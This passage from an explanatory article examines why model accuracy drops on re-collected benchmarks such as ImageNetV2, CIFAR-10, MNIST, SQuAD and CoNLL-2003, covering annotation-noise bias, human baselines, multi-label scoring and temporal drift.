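Two results count somewhat against the idea that the new images come from a different distribution. When the team trained networks to tell old CIFAR-10 test images from new ones, the best was right 53.1% of the time, hardly better than guessing. When they added about 1,000 of the new images to a VGG model's training data, its accuracy on the other half of the new set rose only from 84.9% to 85.1% in one run and 85.4% in another. If the new images differed in some obvious way, the networks should have told them apart more often, and the VGG model should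 have improved more. But both experiments were small and could easily have missed a subtle difference. The first used only 3,200 training images, and the second added only 2% to a training set of 50,000.

### Were the new images harder for people?

Some of the new CIFAR-10 images were misclassified by every model. The team could recognise all of them, but had chosen the images itself, so it tested nine Berkeley graduate students. They labelled 500 old images and 115 new ones in random order. These were roughly the 5% of each set that the fewest models had classified correctly. The students averaged about 77% accuracy on the old images and 78% on the new. Four did better on the old images and five on the new.

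This suggests that what made the new images hard for models didn't make them hard for people. With only 115 new images, though, each student's score has a margin of error of about eight points, and Recht and colleagues call the study preliminary. The study also covers only the hardest images in each set, so it can't show whether the other 95% were equally easy for people. The researchers didn't run a human test on the new ImageNet images.

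### The leading explanation and its limits

Recht and colleagues conclude that a distribution gap is the leading explanation for both drops. They mainly suspect the human labelling step, because its results depend on who the workers are, how much they earn and how the task looks on the screen. Some ImageNet classes also have no clear boundary between them, such as "tusker" and "Indian elephant" or "screen" and "monitor", so two groups of careful workers could easily sort the same photographs differently.

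The three ImageNet variants are strong evidence that small choices in collecting images can change scores by this much, but weaker evidence that those choices caused the whole drop. Tuning could still have inflated every old score by about the same amount, which wouldn't affect the slopes. The gain on TopImages doesn't rule this out, because very easy images could raise scores by more than that amount.

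The experiment also did not identify what makes the new images harder. Recht and colleagues mention object size, photographic filters and unusual poses as possible causes, but tested none of them. Without knowing the cause, we can't tell whether photographs from a real application would look more like MatchedFrequency or more like TopImages, so the 11.8-point drop is a poor forecast for any particular use. The experiment does show that a careful attempt to repeat a benchmark can produce a very different score.

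### The lost digits of MNIST

Researchers could get much closer to the original distribution with MNIST, an older benchmark of small handwritten-digit images created in 1994. Its creators prepared 60,000 test digits but distributed only 10,000, and the other 50,000 were lost. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed them from the larger government collection that the digits came from. They refined their copy of the image processing until their training digits matched the published ones almost pixel for pixel, then applied the same steps to the lost test digits.

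Every model tested made more errors on the recovered digits than on the published 10,000, but the differences were small. The error rate of LeNet-5, an early neural network, rose from 0.82% to 1.08%. A more modern VGG network went from 0.37% to 0.53%, and the best model from 0.24% to 0.32%. Error rates barely changed on reconstructions of the published 10,000, so imperfect copying didn't cause the increase. The models ranked almost exactly the same on old and new digits.

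After 25 years of heavy use of the MNIST test set, accuracy was 0.1 to 0.4 points lower on the second set. Some of that drop may not be due to reuse, because half of the published test digits came from just 48 US Census Bureau employees, so the two sets differ somewhat in who wrote them. Yadav and Bottou conclude that overusing a test set inflates scores much less than people had feared, and that a change in the data is the greater danger. MNIST is an easy task, so the adaptivity gap on ImageNet may be larger, but the second set is the closest thing here to the hidden test set that Recht and colleagues wished for.

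### How models of 2025 and 2026 score

Researchers still use ImageNetV2. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) includes it among its tests of how models perform under a natural change in the data. The best recent models score much higher on it than those of 2018. Their accuracy still drops between the original test set and ImageNetV2, but by less.

Two 2025 papers from Meta report results for several large image models. *DINOv3* reports linear-probe scores, for which researchers leave the network unchanged and train only a simple final classifier on ImageNet's labelled images. *Perception Encoder* reports zero-shot scores, for which the model picks the class name that best matches the picture, without a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels. The table compares these models with the best model of 2018, which was trained on ImageNet in the usual way.

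| Model | Method | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (2018) | Trained on ImageNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |
| DINOv3 | Linear probe | 88.4 | 81.4 | 7.0 |
| Perception Encoder | Linear probe | 89.3 | 81.6 | 7.7 |
| SigLIP 2 | Linear probe | 89.1 | 81.6 | 7.5 |
| Perception Encoder | Zero-shot | 85.4 | 80.2 | 5.2 |
| SigLIP 2 | Zero-shot | 85.0 | 79.8 | 5.2 |

These models do better on the new images than the 2018 line predicts. For DINOv3, the line gives 1.11 × 88.4 − 20.2 = 77.9, and the real score is 81.4. This assumes that the recent papers used MatchedFrequency, the ImageNetV2 variant used to fit the line. Part of the difference may come from extending the line beyond the scores it was fitted to, since Recht and colleagues found that a curve fits better over a wide range. Many recent models are also trained on billions of pictures from the web, where the ImageNetV2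 photographs have been public for years, so some may have been trained on those photographs.

Scores on the original images have levelled off. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports that a new model scores 89.3% with a linear probe, the same as Perception Encoder in the table.

The table lists Perception Encoder and SigLIP 2 under both methods, and comparing their rows suggests where some of the remaining drop comes from. Training a final classifier on ImageNet's own labels raised Perception Encoder's score by 3.9 points on the old images but by only 1.4 on the new ones. For SigLIP 2, the gains were 4.1 and 1.8. The comparison is rough because the scores come from two papers with different set-ups, but more than half of the gain on the old images seems not to have carried over to the new ones. Some of that loss may be a distribution gap and some adaptive overfitting, since the *DINOv3* team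 chose the classifier's settings by its score on the old images.

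## How much of the ImageNet drop did the re-collection itself cause?

Recht and colleagues matched their new ImageNet images to the old ones by selection frequency, with about ten workers judging each image. Ten votes give only a noisy estimate of how often workers in general would select an image. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, showed that this noise made the new test set harder than the old one, even though the estimates were right on average for each image. They estimate that this effect accounts for about 8 of the 11.7 percentage points of accuracy that their models lost on average.

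### Why matching on noisy votes makes a test set harder

An image's true frequency is the share of all possible workers who would select it. The ten workers who see it may select it more or less often than that. Most of the candidate photographs from Flickr were mediocre matches for their class, and few were excellent. A candidate with an observed frequency of 0.75 is therefore more likely to be a weaker image that the ten workers overrated than a stronger one they underrated, and its true frequency is probably below 0.75. The old ImageNet images had already passed one round of selection, so an old image with the same observed frequency is less likely to be overrated. Matching old and new images by observed frequency therefore tends to put harder images in the new set. The error has the same direction in most matches, so it doesn't cancel out over 10,000 images.

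Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching a pile of coins that always land heads with a pile of fair coins. If every coin is flipped ten times, about one fair coin in a thousand will land heads every time. Those ten flips can't distinguish it from a rigged coin, but ten more almost certainly would. Recht and colleagues had the same problem. The new images' average selection frequency looked slightly higher than the old images', but Recht and colleagues had calculated it from the same votes they used to choose the new images.

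### A model with exact numbers

The size of the bias is easy to calculate if the true frequencies follow beta distributions, a family of curves between 0 and 1. Suppose the candidates follow Beta(2,2), which is symmetrical with a mean of 0.5, and the old images follow Beta(3,2), which leans towards 1 with a mean of 0.6. Dividing the second curve by the first gives 2*s*, where *s* is the true frequency. To match the old set's distribution, a builder should therefore accept each candidate with a probability proportional to *s*, so an image with a true frequency of 0.9 should be nine times as likely to get in as one with 0.1.

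The builder can't see *s*, only the number of workers out of ten, *k*, who selected the image. Matching the readings means accepting images in proportion to how much more common *k* is among the old images than among the candidates, and that ratio is proportional to *k* + 2. An image with true frequency *s* gets 10*s* votes on average, so its chance of acceptance is proportional to 10*s* + 2. The image at 0.9 is now less than four times as likely to get in as the one at 0.1 (11 against 3). Multiplying the candidate curve by 10*s* + 2 and rescaling gives

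new set = 10/14 × Beta(3,2) + 4/14 × Beta(2,2)

The new set is a mixture of ten parts resembling the old images and four parts resembling the unfiltered candidates, so its mean frequency is 10/14 × 0.6 + 4/14 × 0.5, or about 0.57 instead of 0.60. With *n* annotators, the candidate-like share is 4/(*n* + 4). Using 40 annotators instead of 10 would reduce that share from 29% to 9%, but no finite number would eliminate it.

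### Counting the votes again

Engstrom and colleagues collected new votes for all of ImageNetV2 and for part of the old validation set. Forty workers judged each image, in grids that mixed old images, new images, other Flickr photographs and a few images from the wrong class. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. The new images were therefore 4.5 points behind, although they had earlier appeared to be 2 points ahead.

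Both averages are well above those of the first study. Engstrom and colleagues attribute this to changes in the set-up, such as better pay and admitting only workers with a good record. Workers could not tell old images from new, so these changes probably had little effect on the difference between the two sets. But a critic could still object that this was a different experiment, so Engstrom and colleagues also looked for the bias in the votes that Recht and colleagues had collected.

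Models scored about 12 points lower on the matched images than on the old ones when the matching used ten votes per image, and about 14 points lower when it used five. This is what one would expect if noise was making the set harder. A second test matched images on five votes and held back the remaining votes. The chosen images averaged 0.71 on the votes used to choose them but 0.69 on the held-back votes.

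The last check removed poor candidates before matching, keeping only images that at least two of four held-back workers had selected. If matching worked, the quality of the starting pool wouldn't affect model accuracy. The matched images' measured selection frequencies hardly changed, but accuracy was about 3 percentage points higher than with the full pool.

These checks show that the bias was present in the original experiment. Ten votes per image are too few to calculate how many points it lowered accuracy by, so the size of the correction depends on the new votes.

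### From 11.7 points to 3.6

Reweighting the new images is the direct way to estimate the score a model would get on them if their true selection frequencies had the same distribution as those of the old images. In an invented example, a model gets 50% of the rarely selected new images right and 80% of the often selected ones. If the new set has equal numbers of each, the model scores 65%. If only a fifth of the old images are rarely selected, the adjusted score is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 80 = 74%.

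The table shows the average gap between the old score and the adjusted new score.

| Method | Remaining gap (points) | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 11.7 ± 1.0 | The original matching worked |
| Reweighting, 5 annotators | 8.5 | Readings equal true frequencies |
| Reweighting, 10 annotators | 7.3 | The same |
| Reweighting, 40 annotators | 5.7 | The same |
| Jackknife | 4.6 | The bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n* |
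| Parametric model | 3.6 ± 1.5 | The chosen families of curves fit the data |

Reweighting by noisy readings repeats the original mistake on a smaller scale, so the gap keeps shrinking as annotators are added. The jackknife is a standard way to estimate what the gap would be with unlimited annotators. It leaves out one annotator at a time, measures how much the estimate changes on average, and multiplies that change by 39, one less than the number of annotators. This correction moved the gap from 5.7 to 4.6 points, so the average change must have been only about 0.03 points, and the result depends on that very small difference. The bias also departs slightly from the 1/*n* pattern the jackknife assumes, in a direction that suggests the correction is too small.

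In their parametric model, Engstrom and colleagues described the true frequencies in each set as a mixture of three beta distributions, and accuracy at each true frequency as a smooth curve. They fitted the curves to the observed votes, allowing for the noise of 40 yes-or-no judgements. The result was stable when they changed the number of free parameters or annotators. This estimate is the lowest and depends most on modelling choices, but the jackknife gives a similar figure. Between 60% and 70% of the original gap seems to come from the mismatch in selection frequency.

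All these methods treat workers as interchangeable, but some tick more boxes than others regardless of the picture. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that accounting for these differences would explain more of the gap. They also point out that the old images had to satisfy both the original workers and those of the re-collection, while the new images had to satisfy only the latter. If the two groups had somewhat different standards, the old images would have an advantage that reweighting by the later votes could not remove.

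The correction also weakens the original study's argument based on the slope of the line relating new scores to old ones. On the models that Engstrom and colleagues tested, the slope falls from 1.13 ± 0.05 to 1.01 ± 0.09. The corrected slope still shows no sign of diminishing returns, but it no longer suggests that better models lose fewer points. The remaining 3.6-point drop could come partly from adaptive overfitting as well as from a distribution gap.

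### The models still lost the points

The re-analysis doesn't change any model's score on ImageNetV2. It shows that the mismatch in selection frequency makes up much of the distribution gap in the three-part sum used earlier. Workers select the new photographs about 81% of the time instead of 85%. That difference lowered the models' accuracy by about 8 points, and a careful team failed to notice it.

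The correction refutes the idea that models lose nearly 12 points on images just as easy as the old ones. It also explains an odd result from the original study, that models did worse on new images even within the same band of selection frequency. Old and new images in the same band had similar measured frequencies but different true ones. The drop was largest in the middle bands, where a measurement based on ten votes is least precise.

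The 8.1 points are an average over the models that Engstrom and colleagues tested, and can't simply be subtracted from a newer model's drop. Perception Encoder's zero-shot score falls by only 5.2 points, so subtracting 8.1 would imply that it does better on the new images than on the original ones.

### How people score on the old and new images

If the new images were mislabelled or too unclear to identify, a lower score on them would be poor evidence about the models. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, checked for this by having five members of their research team do the full 1,000-class task. The five practised on 3,000 old validation images, wrote a long guide to the class distinctions, and then labelled 1,000 old and 1,000 new images in random order. An answer counted as correct if it matched any valid label for the image.

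| | Old images | New images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 |
| AdvProp | 93.6 | 88.3 |
| FixRes | 95.5 | 89.6 |
| Person A | 91.9 | 91.1 |
| Person B | 94.7 | 93.9 |
| Person C | 96.2 | 96.7 |
| Person D | 95.7 | 94.8 |
| Person E | 97.3 | 96.5 |

Each person's score changed by less than a point, while all 72 models in the study lost 5 to 8 points. Even FixRes, which was trained on a billion Instagram photographs, lost about 6. With 1,000 images per set, the change in each person's score has a margin of error of about 2 points, so people may find the new images slightly harder, but a human drop as large as the models' is very unlikely.

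The human scores may be too high, because the participants helped decide which labels were valid and three of them had reviewed the test images more than six months earlier. To limit this bias, Shankar and colleagues hid people's own answers from them during the final review and mixed in predictions from models. The two participants who had never seen the images did as well as the others. Any remaining advantage should apply to both sets about equally, so it would raise the scores without hiding a drop.

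Trained people identified the new images as well as the old ones, although crowd workers had selected the new ones less often. This difference is less surprising because the two groups had different tasks. The crowd workers ticked pictures in a grid, while the trained people spent a median of 26 seconds on each image and could consult their guide and 100 training pictures per class. On the 590 classes of inanimate objects, which require no knowledge of dog breeds, Person C scored 99.1% on the old images and 99.8% on the new, while the model FixRes fell from 95.0% to 89.1%. Most of the new images were evidently clear enough to identify, and the models' errors on them were real.

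### Wrong labels and photographs with several objects

ImageNet gives each photograph one label, usually the search term used to find it. But a photograph of a desk may also show a monitor, and a prediction of "monitor" counts as wrong if the label is "desk". If the re-collected test set has more photographs with several objects, this scoring rule causes part of the drop.

Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, argue that the drop comes mainly from scoring images with several valid labels as if they had only one. They tested 315 models, which lost about 6 to 14 percentage points of accuracy when only the assigned label counted as correct. When any valid label counted, the losses ranged from 0 to 11 points, and 78 models lost less than one point. By their count, about 48% of the new images have several valid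 labels, compared with 16% of the old.

But the labels for the new images came from *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024), while those for the old images came from *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020). If the first project accepted labels more readily, models would gain more on the new images for that reason alone. The choice of procedure does affect the results. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) found several labels on 33.3% of the old images, while the four earlier projects it lists found between 11.0% and 21.6%.

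Shankar and colleagues used a single procedure for both sets, and Anzaku and colleagues quote their figures as 30.0% for the old images and 34.4% for the new, a difference of about 4 points instead of 32. The drop of 5 to 8 points under that procedure is therefore better evidence than the range of 0 to 11. However, it isn't clear which of the three ImageNetV2 variants supplied the images, and two of them are easier than the standard one. The scoring rule probably accounts for some of the drop, but its share can't be added to the 8.1 points for selection frequency, because the two corrections overlap if workers hesitate over the same crowded photographs that have several valid labels.

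Wrong labels also distort the old scores. Beyer and colleagues had five people judge the plausible labels for each disputed image in the old validation set. The original ImageNet labels agreed with the resulting corrected labels for only 90.02% of the images, and two models scored slightly higher. Each extra point of accuracy on the original labels came with 0.86 points on the corrected labels among the less accurate half of their models, but only 0.51 among the more accurate half.

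So some of the recent progress came from guessing which of several correct labels was the ImageNet label. Photographs labelled "desktop computer" nearly always show objects from other ImageNet classes too, so a model that picked one of the valid labels at random would match the original label about 30% of the time. Two strong models matched it 71.1% of the time. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) likewise reports that models predict the ImageNet label of multi-object images much more accurately than choosing among the objects at random would, although in nearly a third of these images the label doesn't describe the object people consider the main one.

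This is a spurious cue like those described earlier, and ImageNetV2 is poorly suited to detecting it. The new images also came from searches for class names, so the same habits probably determined which object in an image supplied its label. A new test set that reproduces these habits can make the original scores look more trustworthy than they are.

According to the newest re-annotation, about 12% of images in the old validation set are mislabelled, including the 3.8% that show no object from any ImageNet class. Volkov and colleagues also estimate that ImageNetV2 has at least 436 mislabelled images. They took images on which two strong models agreed and counted how often the agreed answer conflicted with the label. This happened for 4.74% of the old images and 11.15% of the new ones. But they used corrected labels for the old images and uncorrected labels for the new, so the comparison can't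 show that ImageNetV2 was labelled less carefully. It also assumes that the two models are equally accurate on both sets. If the new images are harder, some of the 436 conflicts are errors by the models, so 436 isn't a true minimum.

### Rules for collecting a benchmark again

Benchmark builders should use separate votes to select images and to measure their difficulty. They can split the annotators into two groups, match new images to old ones on the first group's votes, and report the averages from the second. This takes little extra work and would have revealed the ImageNetV2 problem before release. The same workers should see the old and new images mixed in a single random order, because averages from two different sessions aren't comparable.

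More annotators help, but slowly. In the model with beta distributions, going from 10 to 40 annotators quadruples the cost and still leaves 9% of the set resembling the unfiltered pool. It may be cheaper to improve the pool first, by using one round of votes to discard weak candidates and a fresh round to match the rest. The closer the pool is to the old set, the less harm the noise can do. The same applies to any measured property. For example, matching exam questions by the pass rate among ten students would also produce a harder exam if the new questions came from a harder pool.

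The builder should also label both sets under the same guidelines, collecting all the right answers where an image has more than one, and correct errors in both sets or in neither. Volkov and colleagues had to revise their guidelines repeatedly as new cases came up, which means rechecking images already labelled. They recommend showing trained annotators the predictions of models, because when a model disagreed with their annotators on difficult images, the annotators accepted its answer about half the time. In a re-collected benchmark, these predictions may bias the labels towards the models being tested, so it would be safer to use predictions from models outside the comparison.

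People should take both tests too, as in the study by Shankar and colleagues. If people's scores fall along with the models', the new set is probably harder or worse labelled. If only the models' scores fall, the models are failing on inputs that people can still classify. Finally, the builder of the new set should publish every individual vote along with the averages. Engstrom and colleagues could test their explanation on the original experiment only because they had its raw votes.

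## Do text benchmarks show the same drop when collected again?

In the ImageNet experiment, the photographs and the workers changed together, and the new pictures were less clear examples of their classes. Two studies of language benchmarks had more control over what changed. Miller and colleagues rebuilt a reading test with passages from four sources, including the original source. In *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, Liu and Ritter (2022) rebuilt a test of labelling names in news, using articles from the same news agency published 24 years later.

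### Four new versions of SQuAD

In the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), released in 2016, a model reads a passage from Wikipedia and answers a question about it. The answer is always a span of words in the passage. For example, one passage is about the singer Beyoncé's influences. The model has to find what Mariah Carey's music led Beyoncé to practise, and the answer is "vocal runs".

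Exact match is the percentage of answers that agree word for word with a reference answer. F1 gives partial credit. Precision is the share of the words in the model's answer that are also in the reference answer, and recall is the share of the reference answer's words that the model included. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a model answers "practising vocal runs", it gets an exact-match score of zero but an F1 of 0.8, or 80 on the usual scale, because its precision is 2/3 and its recall is 1.

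SQuAD's test set is secret, so developers had to upload their models to get a score. This let Miller and colleagues run more than 100 leaderboard models, exactly as submitted, on new questions.

The new Wikipedia set uses 48 articles from the same list of 10,000 that SQuAD's builders used, excluding any already in SQuAD's training or development data. It uses the text as it stood around SQuAD's release, with passages matched in length to SQuAD's. The other three sets use New York Times articles from 2015, Reddit posts from January 2016, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. Each of the four sets has about 8,000 to 10,000 questions.

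The procedure for writing questions was the same for all four test sets. One worker on Mechanical Turk wrote and answered up to five questions about a paragraph, then at least two others answered the same questions. The team reused the original interface, instructions, worker requirements and time per task, and adjusted the pay for inflation. The two changes were that the team hired workers directly, because the platform SQuAD's builders had used for hiring no longer existed, and gave each worker at most five paragraphs instead of a whole article.

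Three members of the team also answered about 1,000 questions from each set after practising on 500. The table shows their average F1 and the scores of four models, from one of the strongest to one of the weaker ones.

| | SQuAD | New Wikipedia | New York Times | Reddit | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1 | 92.4 | 95.0 | 92.2 | 92.1 |
| SpanBERT | 94.6 | 92.3 | 92.4 | 85.4 | 84.8 |
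| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 81.2 | 80.8 |
| BiDAF with ELMo | 85.9 | 83.8 | 82.7 | 72.6 | 69.2 |
| BiDAF | 77.2 | 76.5 | 73.8 | 59.6 | 56.2 |

### The same source, and three others

On the new Wikipedia passages, the models' SQuAD scores differed from their old ones by 1.5 points on average, and by no more than 2.7 points for 95% of the models. Human scores fell by 2.7 points, as did the score of XLNet, the top model, so the new questions are probably a little harder or their reference answers a little less reliable. When Miller and colleagues checked part of the set by hand and removed faulty questions and answers, the models' scores rose by 0.86 points on average. They conclude that there is no evidence of adaptive overfitting on SQuAD.

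The average loss is larger by exact match, at 4.6 points. The models' answers apparently still came from the right part of the passage but matched the workers' start and end points less often. Exact match is also closer to the accuracy used for ImageNet, because both score an answer as either right or wrong. Comparing the 1.5-point loss in F1 with ImageNet's 11.7-point loss in accuracy therefore exaggerates the contrast between text and images.

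The reported margin of error on the new Wikipedia scores, about 0.6 points either way, may also be too narrow because, as in the DROP reading test, many questions share a passage. The set's 7,938 questions come from just 48 articles, and another 48 might have given a difference of zero or three points.

The losses grew when the text came from a different source. Models lost an average of 3.8 F1 points on New York Times articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews. By exact match, the losses were 5.75, 20.0 and 24.8 points. People lost 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 F1 points on the same three sets, so most of the models' loss on Reddit and Amazon can't come from unanswerable questions or bad reference answers. Checking the Amazon questions by hand also didn't raise the models' scores, which fell by 0.09 points.

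Stronger models generally lost less. On Amazon reviews, SpanBERT lost about 10 points and BiDAF, a model from 2016, lost 21. On the new Wikipedia passages, BiDAF lost less than a point. Later models such as BERT might have had an advantage on any Wikipedia article because their pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of unlabelled text, included Wikipedia. BiDAF predates that practice, so pre-training on Wikipedia can't be the main reason models lost more on Amazon reviews than on Wikipedia passages.

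XLNet was an exception. On the New York Times set it lost 10.7 points of F1 and about 40 points of exact match, while a variant called XLNet-123 lost only 2.2 points of F1. XLNet's drop remained after the team replaced unusual characters and punctuation. Testing only XLNet would have made newspaper articles look very hard for models trained on Wikipedia.

### What makes Reddit posts and reviews harder?

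Miller and colleagues used the same collection procedure for all four sets, so they reasonably attribute the differences between the sets to the source text. But workers read a passage before writing questions about it, so the text also influences what they ask. A complaint about a blender may prompt different questions than an encyclopedia article would. The drop on a new genre therefore includes the effect of new kinds of question.

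The team tested whether a different mix of answer types explained the drop. They calculated each model's F1 on each answer type in SQuAD's development set, a public counterpart of the test set, then reweighted those scores to match the mix in the new sets, much as Engstrom and colleagues did with selection frequency. The reweighted scores predict the drop from the change in mix alone, so any further drop must have another cause.

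For Reddit, the change in answer types predicted a loss of only 2 to 3 points, compared with the 14.0 observed. Differences in sentence structure between the question and the passage predicted a loss of 1.9 points. The team also labelled 192 questions from each set by the reasoning they require. Questions that need world knowledge to connect different words for the same thing made up 8.3% of the SQuAD sample, 20.3% of the Reddit sample and 18.8% of the Amazon sample. Even so, reweighting by type of reasoning predicted almost no loss, and passage length didn't explain the drop either.

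The models must therefore have done worse on Reddit and Amazon questions than on SQuAD questions of the same type. Their scores dropped less on questions where all the workers gave the same answer, so ambiguous questions may explain part of the drop. Spelling, slang and loosely organised posts may also contribute, but the study didn't test them separately.

Training on more varied data helped some models. Miller and colleagues also tested five entries from a 2019 competition in which developers trained on six question-answering datasets, including SQuAD. The best of them, Delphi, scored 94.7 on SQuAD, about the same as SpanBERT. It scored 88.0 on Reddit and 87.7 on Amazon, higher than any model trained on SQuAD alone, but its drop from SQuAD was still more than twice as large as the drop for people. Other entries gained little or nothing from the extra data, so the number of datasets can't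 be the only factor.

All these models date from 2020 or earlier, and most learned the task from SQuAD alone. Current language models have read far more varied text, including a great deal from the web, so they might not lose 14 points on Reddit posts. The lasting result is that the loss ranged from almost nothing to 17 points depending on where the passages came from, even though the procedure stayed the same.

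### Reuters news from 1996 and 2020

CoNLL-2003 is a benchmark for named entity recognition, the task of finding names in a text and labelling each as a person, an organisation, a location or something else. Its English articles come from the news agency Reuters. Researchers still use it, and *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026) lists results on it for language models and for taggers, the models for this task.

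Nearly all the articles in the CoNLL-2003 test set appeared between 5 and 7 December 1996. To build a new test set, CoNLL++, Liu and Ritter collected Reuters articles from the same dates in 2020, split them into words with the same software, and picked articles at random until they had about as much text as the original, roughly 46,500 words and punctuation marks. A tagger has to mark "Linda Thomas-Greenfield" as a person and "United Nations" as an organisation in one of the new sentences.

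The new set has about 4,000 names, compared with about 5,600 in the old one. Most of the difference comes from sports results and betting tables, which make up 71 of the 231 old articles. One list of odds on a match between Real Madrid and Barcelona contains 59 names. Liu and Ritter removed these tables and found that the models' results hardly changed.

The two researchers labelled the articles themselves, mixing old articles with new ones to check that they were following the original style. They measured agreement with F1, which combines precision (the share of marked names that are correct) and recall (the share of true names that are marked). Their labels for the old articles scored 95.46 against the original labels. On old and new articles that both had labelled, one researcher's labels scored 96.23 against the other's. The best published tagger at the time scored 94.60 on the old test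 set, only slightly below these agreement scores, so changes of a point or so could come from small differences in labelling.

Liu and Ritter trained more than 20 models on the original 1990s training articles, in most cases five times with different random seeds, and tested them on both sets. They report the change as a percentage of the old score. For a recurrent network called BiLSTM-CRF, which processes a sentence one word at a time, it is

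(72.57 − 91.00) / 91.00 × 100 = −20.25%

In points of F1, the same drop is 18.4.

| Model | F1 on 1996 articles | F1 on 2020 articles | Relative change (%) | Pre-training text up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-CRF | 91.0 | 72.6 | −20.3 | 2014 |
| Stanford NLP | 88.3 | 76.6 | −13.3 | none |
| BiLSTM-CNN-CRF | 90.3 | 84.4 | −6.5 | 2014 |
| Flair | 92.5 | 87.3 | −5.6 | 2014 |
| BERT-Large | 91.8 | 89.9 | −2.0 | 2018 |
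| T5-Large | 91.9 | 91.4 | −0.6 | 2019 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 92.7 | 93.3 | +0.6 | 2019 |
| LUKE | 94.3 | 95.3 | +1.1 | 2019 |

BiLSTM-CRF was less than two points behind RoBERTa-Large on the old test set and more than 20 points behind on the new one. Flair fell seven places in the ranking, and T5-Large rose eleven. Image models nearly kept their order on ImageNetV2, so choosing a tagger by its CoNLL-2003 score was riskier than choosing an image classifier by its ImageNet score.

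Both studies include BERT-Large. Its score fell 11.9 points when the test text changed from Wikipedia to product reviews, and 1.8 points when it changed from older Reuters news to Reuters news from 24 years later. The tasks are different, so the comparison is rough, but a change of genre seems to have lowered this model's score much more than a change of date.

### Was it the date or the reuse of the test set?

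Researchers had tuned models to CoNLL-2003 for almost 20 years, so adaptive overfitting could also have caused the drops. To check, Liu and Ritter ran a reshuffling test like the one for CIFAR-10. They pooled all the original articles, drew new training, development and test sets of the same sizes, and retrained the models. If the models had been overfit to the old test articles, they should have scored lower on the resampled test set.

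Fifteen of the 17 models reported for this check scored higher on the resampled test set. BiLSTM-CRF, which had lost the most on the 2020 articles, rose from 91.0 to 93.3. The other two models scored lower. SciBERT, a version of BERT trained on scientific papers, lost less than 0.1 points. XLM-RoBERTa lost 1.4 points on average, but its results varied so much from run to run that the average means little.

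Liu and Ritter had the resources for only one resampled split, and they acknowledge that it may have been easier than average. Shuffling the articles may also make the test easier. The original test set covers a few days in December 1996, and shuffling puts reports from those days in both the training and test sets, so a model may have seen the same names in training. This advantage could hide a small amount of overfitting, but hardly enough to explain a drop of 18 points.

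### Pre-training data and model size

Liu and Ritter conclude that the main cause is temporal drift, the time between a model's pre-training text and the articles it is tested on. Their best evidence comes from ELMo and Flair, two older methods of turning words into numbers that reflect their context. The standard versions were trained on news from 2007 to 2011, and they trained new versions on a billion words of news from 2016 to 2019.

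The version of ELMo trained on newer text scored 90.8 on the 2020 articles, up from 87.1, and lost only 0.3 points on the 1996 articles. Its relative drop shrank from 5.7% to 1.4%. Flair's drop shrank from 5.6% to 2.7%, but more than half of that change came from a 1.6-point lower score on the 1996 articles. Its score on the 2020 articles rose by 1.2 points.

The effect was much weaker for RoBERTa. Liu and Ritter continued pre-training the finished model separately on news from each year from 2007 to 2019. Scores on the 2020 articles ranged only from 92.7 to 93.3, and the differences between years were often no larger than those between runs with the same data. The correlation of 0.55 between the year and the relative change in score suggests that newer text helps a little. But RoBERTa's original training data already included news from as late as 2019, so the experiment doesn't test how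 a RoBERTa model would do if all its text were old.

Pre-training on recent text isn't enough by itself to prevent a drop. SciBERT's pre-training text may run to 2019, but it consists of scientific papers, and SciBERT lost 8.9% on the 2020 news. Differences between models also matter, since three recurrent networks using word vectors of the same age lost 6.5%, 15.1% and 20.3%. Liu and Ritter took the code for these networks from different public repositories, so implementation details may account for some of that spread.

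Larger models usually lost less. T5 is the clearest case, because its versions differ in size but were trained on the same web text from April 2019. The version with 60 million parameters lost 2.9%, the 220 million version lost 1.6%, and the 770 million version lost 0.6%, while the 3 billion version gained 0.7%. BERT's smaller version lost 4.0% and its larger version lost 2.0%. RoBERTa was an exception, as its smaller version gained 1.1% and its larger version gained 0.6%. RoBERTa-Large and BERT-Large are about the same size, but only BERT-Large did worse.

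More labelled examples also reduced the drop, mainly for Flair, the weaker model. Flair lost 9.0% on the 2020 set when trained on a tenth of the training articles and 5.9% when trained on nine tenths. Even with a tenth of the training articles, RoBERTa did slightly better on the 2020 articles than on the old ones. For taggers like RoBERTa, labels from the 1990s still worked in 2020, as long as the model had been pretrained on much newer unlabelled text.

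### The same kind of news from other countries

A tagger that does well on newer articles may still do poorly on articles from other parts of the world. Shan, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Do "English" Named Entity Recognizers Work Well on Global Englishes?*, collected 1,075 English-language news articles from Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Middle East, and Indigenous communities in Oceania and Canada. A tagger built on RoBERTa-Large and trained on CoNLL-2003 scored 92.5 on the original test set and 83.3 on these articles. Its scores ranged from 76.1 on Indigenous news to 85.2 on Asian news.

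Some errors involved names the tagger had little exposure to in training. It marked Garma, an Indigenous Australian festival, as a location in a sentence about the prime minister's attendance "at Garma". When Shan and colleagues replaced "Garma" with "Thanksgiving", the tagger labelled the new word correctly. It also split the Korean name "Yoon Suk - yeol" into pieces, because names with that structure are rare in CoNLL-2003.

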